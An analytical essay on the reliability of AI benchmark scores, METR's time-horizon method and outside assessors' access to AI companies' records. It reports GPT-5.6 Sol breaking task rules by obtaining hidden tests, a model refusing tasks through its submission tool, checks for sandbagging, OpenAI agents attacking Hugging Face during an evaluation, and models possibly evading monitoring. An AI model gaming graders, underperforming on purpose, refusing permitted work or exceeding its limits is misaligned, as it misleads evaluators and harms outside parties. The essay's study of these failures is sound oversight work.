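√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points, so a gap of more than 5 points would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

This calculation treats the two runs as separate random draws of questions. If both runs use the same 500 questions, chance produces smaller gaps. Suppose the model always passes 350 of them, always fails 50, and has an even chance of passing each of the other 100. Its average is still 80%, but only its results on those 100 questions can change between runs. The standard error of one run is then √(100 × 0.25)/500, or 1 point, and a gap of more than about 2.8 points would be surprising.

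In *What a benchmark score actually measures*, LayerLens, which runs AI evaluations commercially, reports testing Qwen3.7 Max twice on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 with the same harness. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, or 353 and 364 passes out of 500. The next table compares this gap with the larger ones, using the simpler formula for separate draws.

| What changed | Gap in points | Items | Standard error of the gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
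|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known (Qwen3.7 Max) | 2.2 | 500 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Prompt and temperature (gpt-oss) | 6 | 198 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Harness (GPT-5) | 11 | 500 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Harness (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 15 | 500 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Harness (GPT-6 Astra) | 37.2 | 55 | at most 6.5 | at least 5.7 |
| Host (GLM-4.6) | over 40 | 198 | 4.5 | about 9 |

Chance can easily explain a ratio below 2, but the ratios for the harness and the host are far too large for chance alone to explain. The row for Astra uses the 55 Semi-Private games that ARC Prize mentioned when it tested Opus 4.8, and assumes that no game can score above 100%.

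Scores on small tests can vary much more between runs. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it. The score OpenAI listed for Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These percentages fit 36, 32 and 34 passes on the 41 private problems in that tier. The drop of about ten points is a difference of four problems, and the standard error of each score is between 5 and 6.5 points. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

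### A different AI judge

Rerunning the grader can change a score even when the model's answers stay the same. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested this on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician first read every problem twice, edited 647, and set aside 247 that an ordinary judge can't mark properly, such as those that ask for a proof or depend on a picture. This left 4,181 clean questions. The revised collection is called Omni-MATH-2.

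Five models answered the clean questions, and two AI judges compared each final answer with the key. One judge was Omni-Judge, a small model that the makers of Omni-MATH had trained for the job, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with GPT-5 mini as judge but not with Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the hardest quarter of the questions, and 3.3 points lower on the easiest quarter.

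Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 clean questions on which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answer, to find out which judge was right. In 14 cases the question or the key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case it rejected an answer that differed from the key only in how far a fraction had been simplified.

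Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate applies only to the 338 answers on which the two judges disagreed. These are about 8% of GPT-5's answers, which suggests that Omni-Judge misgraded around 7% of the total, plus any that both judges misgraded. GPT-5's total score was nearly the same under both judges despite these disagreements, so the errors in its favour must have roughly cancelled those against it.

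Switching to GPT-5 mini as the judge helped Gemini far more than GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 mini wasn't favouring a model from its own company. But it sometimes followed the answer key even when the key was wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs and misses others such as (9, 2), where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong, while Omni-Judge passed it for a bad reason. In 28 other problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that a picture was missing, and GPT-5 mini marked that reply wrong every time.

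### Reruns that match

Scores from different testers sometimes agree. Epoch AI compared AI companies' own GPQA scores with its reruns of a selection of leading models and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. The multiple-choice format probably helped, since it needs no agent tools and leaves little room for dispute over grading. The harness and computing time matter much more on FrontierMath, where Epoch's later runs did not match OpenAI's score for o3. The GPQA comparison could have missed small exaggerations, because 198 questions are too few to detect them.

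Agreement between reruns is also weaker evidence when both use the same faulty software, because it will make the same mistakes each time. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found several such faults in their own code while auditing five safety tests by making controlled changes to the questions. Changing a question's format should leave a model's score about the same, while changing its meaning should often alter the score.

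One of their programs was supposed to change the labels on the answer options, but it stored the new labels in a field that the scoring program never read. For two of the tests, TruthfulQA and BBQ, every supposedly changed prompt was therefore identical to the original. The scores didn't change, which made the tests look robust to formatting. Anyone who reran the same code would have got the same result.

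Another program could parse only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the other 56% wrong. While repairing the label fault, Li and colleagues introduced a new one. The repaired scorer used only the model's most probable words, and if the words it needed weren't among them, every measured change came out as exactly zero. They discovered this only by inspecting the raw probabilities after a rerun.

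They now apply six checks before treating a result as confirmed, including whether the changes reach the scoring program and whether a repair has caused new errors. None of their ten combinations of test and model qualified, and they point out that none could have, because two of the checks are still proposals. This single case study covers two small models, so it shows that an auditor's software can produce a false conclusion but not how often this happens.

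### What others need to repeat a test

A report needs to give enough detail for another tester to run the same thing and to see where a different result came from:

- the exact model version, the date, the host, and any service between the tester and the host
- the harness code and prompts, with the temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and memory settings
- the version of the questions and the answer key, and the AI judge with its prompt if there is one
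- the number of runs, how the tester chose the published one, and how crashes and missing replies counted
- each output and grade, with the standard error of the total.

The saved outputs are especially useful because they can be judged again even after a company has withdrawn the model. Ballon and colleagues could try a second judge without querying the five models again. The program's log also needs to show the prompts the model actually received, since a written description of the faulty label program would not have revealed the fault.

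A company that revises a published score should keep the old figure visible and explain the change. TNW reports a similar suggestion from Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, who says scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

Owners of private tests can't publish all of this without exposing their questions, but they can release the full record for a public sample and repeat some of the private runs themselves. A second run of Astra at maximum effort in both harnesses would cost ARC Prize about $43,000 at the same prices, roughly an eighth of the total for the first twelve runs.

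## Deciding which agent runs count in METR's time horizon

A result can also change without a rerun. In June 2026 the research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and reported three estimates of the model's time horizon: about 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three come from the same runs and differ only in how METR counted the runs in which Sol had broken the rules.

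### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. That figure is human working time, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

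METR needs two kinds of observation to calculate a horizon, the time each task takes a human expert and the grade of each run. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program grades them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model gets six independent runs per task. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of a pass from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

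P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of a pass is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. This is the Rasch formula from the MMLU audits with an added slope, *b*, where ln *h* is the model's ability and ln *t* is the task's difficulty. The difficulty comes from people's working times rather than from the models' own grades, as it does in the Rasch model.

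An invented test has five tasks and six runs of each.

| Human time for the task | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed within the rules | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Passed by breaking the rules | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If reviewers count the nine rule-breaking passes as failures, the model has 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0 passes. These counts are symmetric about the four-hour task, so the best-fitting curve crosses 50% at exactly 4 hours, with *b* about 2.8. It crosses 80% at about 2.4 hours, which is the model's 80% horizon.

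How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to whether a model will pass it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How long the work takes people

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people finish in 4 and 16 hours, the recorded time is √(4 × 16), or 8 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 10. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who does it as part of their job.

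For the remaining tasks, METR has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing whether the task worked. This is usual for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. One attempt at a 16-hour task takes a professional two working days, and if the attempt fails, it adds nothing to the mean.

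These gaps mattered little for early models, which failed nearly all the long tasks whatever their exact length. They matter much more for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimates at 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the data. Opus 4.6 failed few tasks, so a resample that omits some of those failures gives a much longer horizon. David Rein of METR has stressed publicly that the measurement is "extremely noisy", and METR's *February 2026 progress report* calls the suite "nearly saturated". *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise a model's horizon considerably by getting a few tasks of eight hours or more right, through luck or overfitting.

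On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure's regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. 4o4 AI's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's technical note, reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The usual form of this penalty makes the curve less steep. Recent models pass most of the suite, and a flatter curve that still fits those passes falls to a 50% success rate only at longer task lengths. This would explain why the mistake inflated the newest horizons most.

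That correction didn't change any of the human times or grades. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can check how it calculates horizons from the observations and try other assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried a different assumption about the human times. METR's calculation treats each time as exactly known, even if only a few people finished the task or the time is an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

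Failed human attempts had a larger effect. METR leaves them out of the geometric mean, so if two contractors finish a task in 4 and 6 hours and a third gives up after 12, the recorded time is 4.9 hours. A typical contractor would probably need longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual contractors would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The reanalysis is a single forum post, and an AI model wrote nearly all of its code, but the code is public.

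The trend over time is much less sensitive to these errors. If METR's contractors all work twice as fast as typical experts, every human time and every horizon is half what it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the human baseline "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. Such a bias casts doubt on any particular number of hours, but it changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with task length. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

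Task difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time humans need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a steady rate. Difficulty for the models barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading each horizon together with plots that show how well human time predicts AI difficulty, especially as test makers add longer tasks.

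### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

A run breaks METR's rules if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often in Sol than in any other public model it has tested with the same harness.

The table sets Sol's results beside those of the invented model.

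| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 h | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 5.4 h | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as passes | 27 h | over 270 h | not given |

In the invented test, most of the rule-breaking occurs on the two longest tasks, so counting these runs as failures lowers the curve most at that end, and counting them as passes raises it there. If they count as passes, the invented model has 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 passes. It still passes two-thirds of its runs on the 16-hour task, the longest in the test, and its pass rate doesn't fall to 50% on any task, so the 27-hour figure comes from extending the curve beyond the data. Sol's 270 hours, almost seven working weeks, is also an extrapolation, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite.

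Discarding the runs removes evidence about the longest tasks. In the invented test, it leaves three runs of the 8-hour task and two of the 16-hour task. The horizon rises only to 5.4 hours, because four of those five runs are ordinary failures. Sol's results had larger gaps, with no data left for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding runs can also bias the estimate. If a model breaks the rules mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

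METR normally counts runs in which the agent broke the rules as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. It had this policy before it tested Sol, so it did not choose the policy to get a result it liked. This meets Popper's demand for rules about which observations to discard. METR still doesn't consider 11.3 hours, or either of the other two figures, a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, because the result depends so heavily on how METR detects and treats rule-breaking.

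The standard rule measures how long a task Sol can complete while following the instructions. That is reasonable to measure, but it may understate Sol's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut could sometimes have managed without it. When testers blocked access to the solutions on SWE-bench Pro, models still solved roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the tasks whose solutions they had previously looked up. Counting a forbidden shortcut as a failure makes sense for a company that wants to give Sol a job, but underestimating a model's ability is the more serious mistake for an assessor who wants to know whether it is dangerous.

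METR's safety judgment on Sol relied mostly on other evidence. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, citing other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It did not think Sol would enable fully automated AI research. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval of the published account.

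Another option is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can influence how often a model breaks the rules, so clearer instructions might also help. Time Horizon 1.1 made similar repairs, changing or removing tasks that had confusing descriptions, were easy to exploit, or had scoring errors. But each repair makes new results harder to compare with old ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the previous version, though most new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

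The counting problem can also affect which models appear on METR's chart, because METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. In early September 2026, the latest addition in the chart's log was Claude Mythos Preview, from May, and Sol had no entry. If METR leaves out models because they break the rules too often, the trend line will reflect only models that break them less often.

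### Finding the runs that broke the rules

METR fails or discards runs that broke the rules. To find them, it searches the runs with AI models and keywords, and people also flag suspicious runs by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their grades. A full evaluation produces about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, including time to repair tasks and software that fail.

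If the reviewers miss a rule-breaking run, it stays in the data as an ordinary pass. In the invented test, missing one such run of the 16-hour task raises the horizon from 4 to 4.5 hours. Missing all four on that task raises it to 8.1 hours, even if the reviewers catch the other five rule-breaking runs. If they wrongly fail the one legitimate pass on the 8-hour task, the horizon drops from 4 to about 3.6 hours.

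METR doesn't give a miss rate for its review. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, examined how well AI models can do this kind of reading. They wrote instructions for AI "scanners" that search transcripts for four flaws:

- the model had access to the answer or to other information it should not have seen
- a tool or the test environment failed
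- the model could pass by guessing
- the instructions left out something about the format of the answer.

Mohl and colleagues tried the scanners with two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To develop the scanners, five people had reviewed 770 transcripts and rated each possible violation from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear violation that affects whether the task passes). Clear violations were rare, so the researchers also altered some tasks to produce known faults. They then finalized the scanners and tested them on 742 other transcripts, none of which had planted faults.

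The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading random transcripts would probably have missed. They missed others, and their performance varied considerably with the benchmark, the flaw and the model. The human labels may also make the scanners look better than they are. The people who graded the 742 test transcripts could see what the scanners had reported, so they were more likely to notice a flaw that a scanner had found than one it had missed.

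Transcripts can also reveal failures that are poor evidence of a model's ability. Mohl and colleagues cite a review in which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts. They found that one model had used the submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks. A program that checks only the submissions would record those refusals as failures.

A clean sample can show that undetected violations are rare, but only if the readers are good at spotting them. If a share *r* of all transcripts contain a violation and a reader notices a share *s* of these, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is

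(1 − r × s)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts a person or a scanner would have to check, without finding a violation, to rule out a violation rate of 5%. They cautiously assumed that people notice 80% of violations and scanners 50%, which gave about 75 transcripts for a person and 120 for a scanner. If the violation rate were 5%, the chance of finding no violations in that many transcripts would be just under 5%.

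This would not be strict enough for METR. A rate just under 5% among 1,000 runs could mean almost 50 undetected cases, and the invented test shows how much a few of them can matter on long tasks. To rule out a rate of 1%, a person who notices 80% of violations would have to read about 370 transcripts. Reading every passing run of the longest tasks would be more efficient. Six runs of each of 31 tasks make 186 runs, and only those that passed need this check. METR could also measure its miss rate by mixing known rule-breaking runs into the transcripts, much as DeepFact hid sentences with known labels among those its experts reviewed.

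### When the grading program is wrong

A run that follows the rules can still get the wrong grade. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in tests of tool calling, in which a model has to use other software to do things such as change a database or book a trip. They collected the full transcripts of 496 tasks from four families of tests. Three experts read what the user had asked for, what the model did and what state it left the software in, then decided whether the model had succeeded. They settled their disagreements by adjudication. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

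The experts disagreed with the official grade on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. Some of the tests compare the final state of a database with a stored one or require a particular sequence of steps, and these sometimes failed a model that had done the job in another valid way. Others use an AI judge, which sometimes accepted a model's claim to have finished. The audit covered only two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, so the rate could differ for others.

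One of the tests with an AI judge, LiveMCPBench, also gave unstable scores. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 evaluations of the same set-up. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a rival's 5-point lead in single runs would be very weak evidence that the rival is better.

Vaghasiya and Bhat work at CoreThink AI. Their paper introduces a replacement called Tool-Veritas, which first checks facts such as whether a file exists and uses an AI judge only for matters such as the quality of a reply. The judge can't overturn a failed factual check. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that Tool-Veritas's grades matched expert judgments 95.5% of the time, but the same paper proposes and evaluates the tool, so another group should test it.

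Wrong grades affect a time horizon less if they go equally in both directions. Suppose the grader fails a share *e* of the runs that should pass and passes the same share of those that should fail. If the true success rate on a task is *P*, the recorded rate is

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e

When *P* is 50%, the recorded rate is also 50%, whatever the value of *e*. The errors flatten the curve but leave the 50% horizon roughly where it was. The 80% horizon would shift much more. With *e* at 18.5%, a model would need a true success rate of about 98% for its recorded rate to be 80%. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, which it says would be more sensitive to broken tasks.

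Undetected rule-breaking does not cancel out in this way, because it only adds passes. METR also reports that agents' performance drops substantially when METR judges their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic grader. Part of that drop probably comes from a stricter standard, as with the maintainers who judged SWE-bench patches.

### New tasks in November

METR has since made its tests longer and less dependent on automatic grading. It published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*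 (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some of the models' capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

Other new tasks are more open-ended and test the kind of judgment that AI research requires. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

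With longer tasks, METR can find where the strongest models begin to fail, which it could no longer do with the old suite. Longer tasks also make it harder to replace estimated human times with measured ones, since each attempt at a month-long task would take a contractor a month. The open-ended tasks shift the uncertainty to the grades. When a researcher decides the grade, a model can't pass by discovering a hidden test, but another researcher may disagree with the grade. METR could measure how often this happens by having two people score each design separately, without telling them whether a model or a person wrote it.

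## Outside assessors and the records only a company holds

METR holds the transcripts of its own tests and can ask a second person to read them. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Readers can't check that figure in the same way because the evidence is in Anthropic's internal messages and documents. Anthropic's own models did the rating.

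### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic examined its work records, including Slack messages, and put less than 1% of the work at AL4 in February and 26% in August.

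Distinguishing AL3 from AL4 takes judgment. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to speed up a program, corrects it twice and accepts the result. That might be close direction or ordinary supervision, and a Slack message such as "Claude fixed the loader" wouldn't be enough to tell which. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

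Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the rating model recognises 90% of the work that Claude really led and wrongly gives the same label to 10% of the rest. If Claude led a share *p* of the work, then

recorded share = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

A recorded 26% would then mean a true share of 20%. But with those error rates the index could never fall below 10%, and in February Anthropic recorded less than 1%. So the rating model wrongly gave the label to at most about 1% of the work that month. A rating model that gives the label too readily is therefore a poor explanation for the rise to 26%, unless Anthropic changed that model or its instructions in between, or borderline cases became much more common. Borderline cases may well have become much more common, since a model that rarely comes close to leading a task produces few of them.

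Anyone with access to the records could test the index by rating a random sample of the work again. If two people independently rated 200 pieces, the standard error of their estimate would be √(0.26 × 0.74/200), or about 3 percentage points.

The same announcement described how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. After the agents act, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those are sent to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. So even inside the company, AI systems make nearly all of these observations.

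Outsiders who doubt a company's claims about itself can usually offer only another estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff work sped up by about 1.55 times, well short of fourfold. The post calls this a low-confidence guess and adds that well-informed Anthropic employees probably think the true figure is closer to 1.5 than to 4, which someone with inside access could check by asking them.

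### Answers taken on trust

Assessors used to see very little beyond the model. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a caveat from that work that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version, and that ARC would have to do its own fine-tuning (further training). It also quotes METR saying that the companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements with them yet.

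By August 2025 METR was also asking for written answers. For its evaluation of GPT-5, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. METR had also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning text and judged it unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose. Reasoning text is good evidence on that point only if the developer hasn't trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of it. An assessor who can only send prompts to a model can't check its training history, so they have to rely on the developer's answer.

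A company's written answer is some evidence, because employees who know the facts could expose a false one. But it is still the company's own account, and its value depends on whether the people who wrote it had looked at the records.

METR saw more kinds of evidence later in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR lists this evidence as existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this material, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

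In 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence for each major claim clearly, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit some non-public evidence from the report. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see how the company's revisions changed METR's opinion, which is unusual for a dispute over confidential evidence.

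For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon depended on how METR counted rule-breaking runs, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version, a version without guardrails, and the raw reasoning text. OpenAI also updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. In exchange, METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement and needed approval for its post from OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

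METR explained in a footnote that it and OpenAI informally understood this approval as a check for confidential material, not a judgment on METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also pointed out that a model might learn to evade the company's monitoring, and that testing before release cannot rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

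OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which OpenAI published on 29 May, recommends ways to design evaluations that validly assess the most advanced models. According to the playbook, many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform emerging standards. Its experience of being tested is useful, but it has a conflict of interest in helping to write the rules for assessments it has to pass.

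### Gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face during an evaluation. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, went to OpenAI to investigate. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, says a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

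If they had left after two days, they would have based their findings on an incomplete record. They noticed these gaps, but an assessor who receives a selection of files may be unable to tell what is missing. A list of every run, with dates and file sizes, would help if it came directly from the computers that ran the agents.

The researchers could not read even all the files they did have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong. Outside assessors on short visits therefore have the same problem as the companies, which also leave most of the reading to AI.

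OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted that their drafting and redactions were also influenced by a concern that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. No contract can remove that pressure as long as companies can choose whether to invite them.

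### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

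The terms of METR's access to Anthropic were announced on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

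METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Most evaluators will have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but have similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working at the lowest level as it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Secrecy is easier to justify for this subject than for almost any other, since a published detail might help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic could protect those details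 with redactions alone, so it doesn't need a right to approve the whole text.

METR had meanwhile been working at Anthropic on an earlier project with its own terms. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. In a report published on 5 November, they concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that readers who looked only at public models could still believe that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to believe. Outsiders can't rerun those models, so only Anthropic and its guests can repeat the observations behind this part of the case.

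Under the terms of that project, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the hidden material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's statement in German. METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

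Given that warning, the redactions are a more serious problem than they would be for a plain measurement. If METR had only reported a hidden number, a reader would need to trust that METR had copied it correctly. Here, another expert might have read the same files and reached a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risk METR was describing. The argument is serious, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence about the causes of rapid progress.

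Despite the redactions, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The narrower redaction rules for METR's embedded staff might have kept more of the evidence public, depending on how much of it Anthropic would count as model architecture.

### OpenAI's four agreements

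OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but each agreement covers a limited subject. The table draws on the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi and in Mother Jones. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

| Assessor | Subject | Records OpenAI agreed to open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour |
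| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, training and evaluation transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and relevant results, safety documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

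All four firms can examine more than written policies. METR can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed and decide what to search for first, but only within one training run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

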